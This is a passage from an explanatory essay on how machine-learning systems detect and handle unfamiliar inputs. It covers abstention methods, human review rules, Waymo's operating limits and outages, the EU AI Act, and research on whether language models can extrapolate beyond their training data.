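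### Why no detector works for everything

These failures don't rule out a score that works everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how well any method could classify familiar inputs and flag novel ones if it learned only from familiar examples. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the method's error approaches the lowest that the available models can achieve. This must happen at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration.

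There is a mathematical proof that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible combination of training data and new data. One obstacle is overlap between the two. Suppose a new lung disease sometimes produces scans that look exactly like ordinary pneumonia. Whether to flag such a scan depends on how often the new disease produces it, and the training scans contain no information about that.

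Even when novel data does not overlap with familiar data, standard fully connected networks are guaranteed to be able to learn to detect it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but so many images are possible that the guarantee has little practical value.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including some where novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers need different detectors for different situations. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* adds that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the required amount of data vary from case to case. This improves the theory, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell when the training set is large enough.

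### When models that fit the data disagree

A detector based on disagreement does not need examples of novelty. It uses the fact that training data leave some predictions undetermined. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, turn this into a definition of extrapolation uncertainty, adapted from work by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen. They consider a class of models and a measure of distance between inputs. For a distance δ, the extrapolation uncertainty is

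U(δ) = the largest value of TV(P(·|x′), P′(·|x′)),

where x′ can be any input within δ of the support, and P and P′ can be any two models in the class that make identical predictions everywhere on the support. TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outcomes. If one model gives "yes" a 90% chance and "no" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.3.

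U is zero on the support by definition, and it never decreases as δ grows, because a larger δ includes more inputs. A class is "extrapolable" if U is zero at every distance, which means that any two members of the class that agree on the support also make the same predictions everywhere else.

The same idea works for braking distances, with the difference measured in metres instead of probabilities. Suppose the support is every speed from 40 to 80 km/h. If the class contains all curves that rise by between 0 and 1.5 metres for each extra km/h, two curves that agree up to 80 km/h can differ by 75 metres at 130 km/h. If the class contains only straight lines, any two that agree between 40 and 80 km/h are the same line, so the uncertainty is zero everywhere, even though the straight line in the original example underestimated the braking distance at 130 km/h by 23 metres.

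So low extrapolation uncertainty shows that the data and the assumptions together determine the answer, but the assumptions may still be wrong. Cen and colleagues' method for language models has the same limitation. It makes random changes to a prompt, such as inserting synonyms, before the model predicts the next token. They prove that the right kind of random change can reduce the uncertainty to zero. But replacing every prompt with the same random text would also reduce it to zero, because the predictions would no longer depend on what the user wrote. Their experiments provide separate evidence that milder changes improve the generated text.

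### Abstaining with a guarantee

Disagreement is much more useful if the correct rule is in the class. Suppose a battery works within one unbroken range of temperatures, and tests show that it works at 10°C and 30°C but fails at −20°C and 60°C. Every rule in the class that fits these tests gives the same answer between 10°C and 30°C, below −20°C and above 60°C. The rules disagree only between −20°C and 10°C and between 30°C and 60°C, so a model that abstains there will never be wrong.

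Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, extended this to much richer classes of yes-or-no rules and to new inputs of any kind, including ones that an adversary has chosen. Their method, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new cases. It works as follows:

1. Train a model h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another model that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases.
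3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, then repeat the search on the remaining cases until no such model exists.

The models in the search include the correct rule, which agrees with h on the training examples because h fits them perfectly. If h were still wrong on many of the remaining cases, the correct rule would disagree with it there and the search would not have ended. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new cases of the same kind.

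With n labelled examples and n unlabelled cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model rejects at most a share ε of familiar cases and makes errors on at most 2ε of the new ones, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight-boundary rules on nine variables, d is 10. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, ε is about 3.4%, so errors are at most 6.8%. With 10,000 of each, the limit on errors is 57%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula would require enormous amounts of data for them.

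The guarantee does not limit how many new cases the model rejects. If those cases are nothing like the training data, it may have to reject all of them. A hospital could therefore have a model that makes few errors but leaves nearly all the work to its doctors.

Rejecting unreliable inputs also requires choosing how to balance errors against rejections. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related method that rejects at most a share η of familiar cases and limits errors on accepted new cases to roughly (λ + training error)/η. As in Ben-David's bound, λ is the lowest total error that any one model achieves across the old and new settings. If λ and the training error add up to 0.2%, rejecting up to 10% of familiar cases limits errors to about 2%, while rejecting up to 2% limits them only to about 10%.

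Rejectron's guarantee also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. It could apply to scans that show signs of a new disease, such as the COVID-19 scans Goldwasser and colleagues use as an example, but not to the blood pressure readings whose correct label changed in 2017.

The unlabelled batch is also essential because an adversary who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, but the cluster is suspicious. An emergency department can't always wait for a batch, though a website that reviews flagged images once a day can.

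Abstention can also burden some people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial software that guessed gender from faces and was highly inaccurate for people with dark skin. Rejecting most of those faces would reduce the errors but create a different inequity. The researchers recommend collecting more varied training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

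### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A hospital might first want to know whether to use a model on its patients at all. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) presents methods that accept or reject an entire set of new cases. When a method accepts, it supplies a model that probably has low error on those cases. It will also probably accept if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

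One method compares the averages, spreads, correlations and more complicated statistics of the new inputs with those of the training distribution. If any of them differ too much, it rejects the whole set of inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled training data and uses that to classify the new inputs. For many simple types of rule, matching these statistics is enough to prove that the polynomial's accuracy carries over to the new inputs.

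The proofs hold for any distribution of new inputs, but they require well-behaved training inputs, such as ones that follow a bell curve in every direction. When no rule fits both settings perfectly, the error on an accepted set can be as large as a multiple of λ, and the researchers prove that no method can avoid this dependence. Measuring λ still requires new labels. The method may also reject a set whose differences are harmless, because it is required to accept a set only when the distributions match.

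Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole batch is as hard as finding the unreliable cases within it, up to a reasonable amount of extra computation. When a batch method rejects, it has detected a difference between the training inputs and the new ones. Their procedure uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions, then abstains in the regions that contain mostly new cases.

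Researchers already had strong reasons to think that case-by-case abstention takes impractically long for some basic rules, including straight boundaries, if the training data can have any distribution. The result extends this concern to judging whole batches. But the difficulty disappears for straight boundaries if the method can choose inputs and get their correct labels before it sees the new cases. In practice, experts could label well-chosen examples during development instead of only reviewing outputs later.

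### Stopping partway through a task

A system that takes a series of actions has to decide repeatedly whether to continue. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to systems that learn by copying an expert. For a driverless car, the training data could be recordings of human drivers with their steering commands. To handle a new city, the method also needs recordings of the same kind of expert driving there, but these can be dashcam footage without the commands.

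The car follows one learned policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. A few other policies that fit the same training data serve as validators. The car continues while they all agree with the main policy and stops at the first disagreement. For policies that don't involve chance, the number of validators needed for a given level of error does not grow with the length of the journey.

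The guarantee limits how much worse the car does than the expert before it stops, and how often it stops in its original environment. It does not cover what happens after the car stops. Goel and colleagues imagine a car trained on dry roads that pulls over safely in a blizzard. On a motorway bridge with no hard shoulder, stopping could cause a crash.

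## Rules that hand unfamiliar cases to a person

In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022), Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that a model report whenever it has extrapolated. They would have a human expert review its decision if it has extrapolated a long way.

### Half the files

Yousefzadeh and Cao define extrapolation by the convex hull. For each new case x, their method finds the nearest point in the hull by choosing the weights that minimise the distance

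‖x − (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N)‖,

where the weights meet the same conditions as in the ordinary hull test. If the case is inside the hull, the distance is zero. If it is outside, comparing it with the nearest point shows which variables put it there, which is more use to a reviewer than a bare yes or no. Categories need an extra condition, because the average of a nurse, a farmer and a programmer is a person who is partly each. The method can therefore require the nearest point to have a single occupation.

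The share of test cases that fell outside the hull was 52% in US census data used to predict income and 54% in a credit-risk dataset from FICO. It was about 15% in the health records of military veterans with HIV, even though the training set had 838,860 records and only 23 variables. The share would be close to 100% for images, but the hull might be useful for tables like these.

The census test set has 16,281 people, so the experts would receive about 8,500 files. At five minutes a file, reviewing them would take roughly 700 hours. Exempting the near misses would reduce the number of files, but Yousefzadeh and Cao don't give a threshold.

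They also don't compare a model's error rates inside and outside the hull. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the 8,500 files contain more mistakes than the other 7,800, which is the main thing an employer or lender would want to know before paying for the 700 hours. Barbiero's team made the comparison on other tables and found only a modest gap.

In their companion commentary, Yousefzadeh and Cao anticipate that critics will ask for evidence that extrapolation is undesirable, and call the request "beside the point". They argue that governments publish their spending without implying that all of it is corrupt, and that publication lets other people find the part that is. This is a fair argument for disclosing extrapolation, which takes little effort because a computer can do the calculation quickly. It is a weaker argument for expert review, since an auditor told to investigate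 half of all government spending would want some reason to suspect that half.

The commentary proposes a clause for Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. The clause would have required every decision by an AI system to come with a statement of whether the model had extrapolated. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 has no such clause.

### A very ill patient

One of the veterans, whom Yousefzadeh and Cao call Bob, is about as far outside the hull as the average case outside it. Some of his measurements differ greatly from those of the nearest point in the hull.

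| | Bob | Nearest point in the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 59 | 54 |
| Body mass index | 15.6 | 19.9 |
| Creatinine | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Estimated kidney filtration rate | 5 | 88 |
| Platelet count | 256 | 133 |

A filtration rate below 60 indicates kidney disease. Bob's kidneys have almost stopped working, while the nearest average of training patients has a healthy rate. A doctor would want to know this before relying on a prediction for Bob.

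The distance is harder to interpret. Yousefzadeh and Cao put Bob 189 units from the hull, but those units mix years, cell counts and blood concentrations. The difference in platelet count contributes 42% of the squared distance, while the tenfold difference in creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, contributes 0.3%. Many European laboratories record creatinine in micromoles per litre, and in those units the same gap would be about 870 instead of about 10, and would outweigh everything else. Changing the units can't move a patient into or out of the hull, but it changes how far outside he is and which point is nearest. The proposed rule sends cases to experts according to how far the model has extrapolated, so the choice of units would partly decide who gets a review. Developers can rescale every variable by its spread, but that is also a choice that affects the distance.

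FICO's credit data use negative numbers as codes, and −8 means that there is no usable record. One applicant has −8 for the burden of instalment debt, and the nearest point in the hull has 12. Yousefzadeh and Cao count this difference among the applicant's more significant extrapolations, although the −8 only marks a missing value. The figure of 54% is therefore less trustworthy than the other two, and an automatic report on this applicant would mislead a loan officer about what was unusual.

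### Writing the boundary first

Engineers of driverless cars describe their boundary in words. California requires each company to state its operational design domain, which includes limits on geographic area, type of road, speed and weather. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), little more than a page plus maps, covers every type of road that passengers might need, including freeways, at all speed limits and hours of the day, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless trips when snow or ice has built up widely on the roads. A car that meets conditions outside its operating limits has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over.

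Waymo's list excludes so little that it covers most strange situations. For example, it doesn't exclude roadworks, police officers directing traffic, or traffic lights that have lost power.

In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for two lists of operating conditions. The first, the operational domain, covers the whole system. Aircraft makers have always described much the same thing, though less formally. The second, the operational design domain, covers in finer detail the component that contains the model. For a camera that helps pilots land, the first list might include "daylight approaches to paved runways", and the second might give ranges for the angle of approach, the height of the sun and the size of the runway in the image. Engineers use the second list to choose the training data, and later to monitor the data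 the model receives in flight.

EASA's approach reverses the order of work behind the hull test. A developer who computes a hull draws a boundary around the existing data, including any empty regions in the middle. EASA has engineers set the range first and then find data to fill it, so they have a chance to notice an empty region before the aircraft flies. Getting from the first list to the second is still difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says EASA offers "only limited guidance" on it.

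EASA considers the range of a system's data, but its concept paper also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, a person makes every decision with the software's help. At Level 2, the software may act, but the person can override it at any time. The paper leaves Level 3, where the software has full authority, for later guidance. For now, the agency also will not accept machine learning in the functions whose failure would be most serious. These limits apply however well the training data cover the conditions of flight, because the agency does not yet have enough experience with the methods for checking such models.

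### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation before crossing, a precaution from the early days of the service. These requests spiked during the blackout, the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

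*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco gives the exact number as 1,593 and adds that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some stopped more than once. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stoppage as a car. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and an ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. One city employee spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

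Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The agents don't watch the cars and only respond to requests. If staffing was similar in December, the average load during the blackout looks light. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to requests, spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., there would have been about 640 requests an hour, or nine per agent.

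But the requests were not spread evenly. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars run into difficulty independently, about eight will send requests in a typical minute, and more than 25 will do so in the same minute only once in several years. A company can staff for that, but if a blackout raises every car's chance to 30%, about 240 requests will arrive in one minute. Unfamiliar conditions often affect many cases together, as a new disease or a financial crash would, so a rule that hands unfamiliar cases to people creates the most work when those people are already busiest.

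Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and remote staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to untangle them, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

Waymo responded by involving people less at each junction. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and Wang quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". People still use their judgement, but they give one instruction to the fleet instead of thousands of separate answers. This seems sensible for a manoeuvre that the cars had already performed thousands of times, though it would be much riskier for one they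 were bad at.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has enough staff for the next emergency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports on an inquiry that began in February 2026. All seven companies the office contacted refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars.

### Closed lanes on an approved road

Waymo's cars have also failed in ordinary conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety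 Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of the month over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

The failure happened within the approved operational design domain, which included freeways and did not exclude roadworks. The company already knew about the problem, since it had paused freeway trips and made changes after similar incidents in May.

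The cars may still be safe overall despite the freeway incidents. Waymo says they have been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, though Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cautions that the software has kept changing over that distance. The incidents show that a boundary defined by road types and weather conditions cannot pick out the stretch of road where a car will go wrong. But once regulators had seen the failures, they could use that boundary to take away freeways and leave the service running on city streets.

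### Oversight according to what is at stake

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as deciding who gets credit or a job, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in ways the developer could reasonably foresee. The amount of oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

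Under this rule, a credit-scoring model needs human oversight even if every applicant closely resembles the training data, while a film recommendation system does not need it even for very unusual viewers. The range of the training data matters less directly, because Article 10 requires the data to be sufficiently representative, and under Article 14 the people in charge must be able to notice anomalies, disregard an output and stop the system.

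These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but EASA has proposed specifications that would extend the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation.

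Basing oversight on the stakes avoids the main weakness of a novelty rule, which would miss the blood pressure readings whose correct label changed while the readings stayed the same. But Article 14 does not say which of a bank's 16,000 decisions a person should look at, or how closely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) say the Act assumes that human oversight is an effective way to regulate AI, and they criticise this assumption as "asserted without evidence". They argue that a person whose job is to approve decisions the software has already made may provide only a "veneer" of oversight. They add that putting a person in the loop can work, but that whoever designs the system has to show that it does.

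### Whether the reviewer gets it right

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car coming upon a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

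Up to that point, the handover had worked as designed. The software detected that it was uncertain, the car waited, and a person answered. But the agent's answer was wrong, and the car would have done better to stay where it was. Five other drivers at the scene also passed the stopped bus. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this car followed it.

This is a single case, and the agent was answering an open question. Reviewers more often see the software's answer before they give their own, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. Article 14 names this problem and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of it, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from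 an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

Those figures are worrying for any rule that shows a person the model's answer along with each doubtful case. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,500 scans, 300 of which the model had misread, and the radiologists corrected all 300. If they had performed like the most experienced group in the experiment, they would have corrected about 140 of the mistakes and introduced about 210 new ones among the 1,200 scans the model had read correctly. Grading a mammogram leaves more room for disagreement than many diagnoses do, so the real result might be much better. But a hospital can't assume that review removes more errors than it adds. It could ask radiologists to record their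 own reading before they see the model's, although that would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

Yousefzadeh and Cao cite research suggesting that people, like models, make more mistakes when they extrapolate. They take this as a reason for caution about models, but it also matters for choosing reviewers, because a case that is unfamiliar to the model may be just as unfamiliar to the reviewer. Bob's case is better suited to human review because a kidney specialist treats patients like him every week, even though hardly any of the veterans in the training data had kidneys as bad as his.

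## Language models and what lies outside their training data

The veterans' health records had 23 variables, so a computer could show that Bob was outside the training data and which measurements put him there. Nobody can do this for a question typed into a leading language model. Developers rarely publish the training data, which include much of what people have written, and there is no agreed list of variables for comparing a question with the data.

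The earlier definitions of range don't help much. If a request is inside the range only when it exactly matches something in the training data, almost every long request is outside, including many that models handle easily. If the range includes anything that the source of the training data could have produced, almost any intelligible text is inside, because somebody might have written it. The range also keeps changing, because when developers find a task that a model does badly, they can collect examples of it and train the next model on them.

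### A compiler in another language

Jeremy Howard compares language models to curves that go wrong past the edge of their data. His main example is a compiler for the programming language C that Anthropic had its model Claude write. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Howard says Anthropic called this "clean-room" work because Claude had no access to the source code of other compilers during the task and wrote its own in a different language, Rust.

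Howard was not persuaded. Chris Lattner created Clang, a widely used C compiler, and LLVM, the software underneath it. Howard says the training data contained that work many times over, and he considers rewriting it in Rust "a style transfer problem". His best evidence is a design choice that Claude's compiler shares with Lattner's software and that no other compiler makes. Lattner now thinks it was a mistake. A shared mistake is a good sign of copying, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the compiler, and human programmers learn from LLVM too.

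Howard also relies on his own research. Language models type about 90% of his new code. But when he asks them to design something that people haven't designed many times before, they design something that looks similar on the surface. This is no use to him, since he is usually trying to get away from the similar thing.

He thinks models are good at "compositional creativity", a term he takes from Margaret Boden's work on creativity that means combining existing ideas. He puts their recent solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in this category, though he is relying on what mathematicians have told him. He also concedes that nobody yet knows how much models can achieve this way, because the training data are so large and can be combined in so many ways.

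### What is left outside?

That concession weakens the argument a good deal. If a C compiler in Rust counts as inside the data because the data contains both compilers and Rust, then "inside" covers everything people have written and everything anyone could make by combining it. It is hard to name a task that this leaves out. People can then explain any success or failure afterward by calling the task inside or outside the data, but they can't predict either one.

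Missing context could also explain many of Howard's failures. A model starts a conversation without knowing what the user has already tried, why it didn't work or what would count as a good answer. In original research, most of that information is in the researcher's head. If the model succeeds after a user adds two pages of background, the task's distance from the training data cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because the training data didn't change.

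Howard's standard would also exclude a lot of human invention. Several groups often solve an old problem at about the same time, soon after somebody publishes the last idea they needed, which suggests that they too were combining existing ideas. Models may still be much worse at this than people, but the claim that "they only recombine" doesn't establish that, because it is partly true of both.

### Extrapolation guided by the prompt

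*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) argues that language models do more than string together likely words but do not reason as people do. It proposes that they extrapolate from "priors", the patterns they absorbed in training. The prompt determines which priors a model uses, so the paper calls this process context-directed extrapolation.

In one example, the prompt is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A Llama model trained only to predict text answers 12, which requires working out that the rule is to add the numbers and then add one. In another, a prompt explains that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, and models then interpret the phrase correctly in new sentences. The phrase was invented for the test, so the models could not have memorised it.

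The training data still matter. Models can continue a pattern of random symbols, but they do it less well when those symbols were rare in training. Models available a few years ago were also less accurate when researchers asked them to do arithmetic in base nine instead of base ten.

Howard says that models can't extrapolate, while Bonial and colleagues say that models solve tasks by extrapolating. But they describe fairly similar behaviour, and much of their disagreement is about what "extrapolation" means.

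Their account is easier to test than Howard's, because they name a result that would count against it. If a model kept applying its knowledge to new situations even when the prompts ruled out any help from training priors, the account would be incomplete. But outsiders can't easily tell which priors a commercial model has, so they could still explain a failure afterward by assuming the relevant prior was weak. The account also covers only models that work with text alone, not agents or systems that use tools, which can run a calculation or test their own code.

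The paper recommends human involvement in high-impact decisions, especially where errors would have serious consequences and someone might manipulate the prompt. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, this advice depends on the stakes, so people can follow it without locating the edge of the training data.

### One move from solved

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by training a model themselves, so they know exactly what it learned from. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) did this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He trained a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions and nothing else. Each solution was written as 16 symbols for the starting board, followed by the tiles to move and a full stop.

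The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. Memorising answers would not have been enough, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person would not have caught them.

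Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The easiest boards were therefore far outside the training distribution, and someone who knew how Bhatia chose the boards could have predicted that the model would have trouble with them. This is good evidence for Howard's general idea. It is also a reason to be cautious about human judgement, because a supervisor who had only watched the model solve hard boards would probably have trusted it with an easy one.

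Even in this simple example, whether a board is outside the training data depends on whether it is described as a position or as a prompt. Every training solution passed through one of the two boards that are a single move from solved, so the data contained those positions a million times. But they appeared as the result of earlier moves, and almost never as prompts, which write out the starting board in 16 symbols.

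### Old operations in new combinations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem in the table applies two operations in a row.

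| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Steps correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace twice | Replace twice | 100% | 100% |
| Replace twice; replace then move; move then replace | Move twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace then move | Move then replace | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the models had trained on both operations but not on moving twice, and they got almost every answer wrong despite writing the right steps. In the third row, they wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answers, because the order of these operations makes no difference and APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. A reviewer who judged the answers by the steps would have misjudged them in both cases.

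Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on a model's expected error in use:

error in use ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n).

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. (As printed, the bound is safe only for a model chosen before anyone drew the training examples. A model that simply memorised them would have no training error and could still fail on new cases from the same distribution.)

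The distance Δ can't distinguish the last two rows of the table. It equals 1 in both because the training data contain none of the tested combinations, and at that value the bound allows any amount of error. Yet the models got nearly every answer wrong in one case and every answer right in the other.

The failures were also easy to repair. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with examples of the missing kind, only about 0.015% of the data, it quickly learned to handle them. They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Still, a network can fit three combinations of two operations without learning how combining works in general. The experiment is good evidence that models can fail this way, but it can't show how often a model trained on a huge variety of tasks will do so.

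### Harder problems and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on mathematical problems that differ from the training problems in three ways, adapted from Boden's categories of creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Compositional problems combine skills that the model learned separately. Transformative problems need a different strategy from the one that worked in training.

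For example, suppose we want to count the five-letter strings made from the letters a, b and c in which no letter appears more than four times. We can count all 3⁵ = 243 strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves 240. This is much quicker than going through the cases one by one.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on sets of 1,000 problems. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The model often became good at two separate skills but improved little on problems that combined them. On problems that needed a new strategy, its accuracy was often 0% even after training. For one type of matrix problem, training cut accuracy on the new version from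 about 70% to about 40%.

This ordering is more informative than a single line between inside and outside the training data. But to label a problem transformative, someone has to know which methods fail on it and which one works. In one transformative setting the model gained ten points, and the researchers found on checking its work that the old method still solved some of the supposedly new problems. If experts can misjudge problems they wrote themselves, they can hardly label a problem reliably when nobody has solved it.

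In these experiments, "new" means absent from the 1,000 training problems, so Qwen may have learned some of the "new" strategies from its earlier training data. The study also tested larger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy fell to near zero on the hardest levels. These models date from early 2025, so the results don't show what the best models can do now.

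François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test solvers on rules that are meant to be unfamiliar. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The rules use ideas that most children understand, such as counting and symmetry, so a critic can still call a correct solution a recombination of familiar ideas.

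OpenAI's o3 scored higher on these puzzles when it used more computation on each one. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, the higher of the two o3 scores mentioned earlier took 172 times as much computation as the lower. The model's training data was the same for both, so distance from that data can't explain the improvement. A model's performance on new problems depends partly on how much computation it can use.

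### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says people had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the rotation maps that line into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in a kind of infinite-dimensional space called a separable complex Hilbert space. They wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, every transformation that respects addition and scaling and can't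 stretch vectors without limit) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace. The Spanish-language mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

If "cannot extrapolate" means that a model can't produce important results that were missing from its training data, these proofs refute the claim. The proofs may recombine known techniques, as Howard said about the Erdős problems, but so do human proofs. A formal proof is a sequence of permitted steps from axioms and earlier theorems. If a defender of the claim counts recombining known material as staying inside the data, then practically all of mathematics is inside, and the claim rules out almost nothing.

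A more modest version of Howard's claim could still be right. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%, and some of the others may have needed the kind of idea that models are bad at finding, or may just have been very hard. Calling the problems "new" would not have helped anyone predict which ones would get results, because the label presumably fits the other 3,600 equally well.

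### Checking the proof

Mathematicians could trust these results without first deciding how novel they were. A formal version of Anthropic's counterexample passed computer proof checkers. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for the same kind of check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however closely the proof resembles the training data.

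People still have to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's papers came without checkable code, so mathematicians have to read those or have them formalised. If reading time is short, it makes more sense to spend it on the unchecked papers than on the most original ones.

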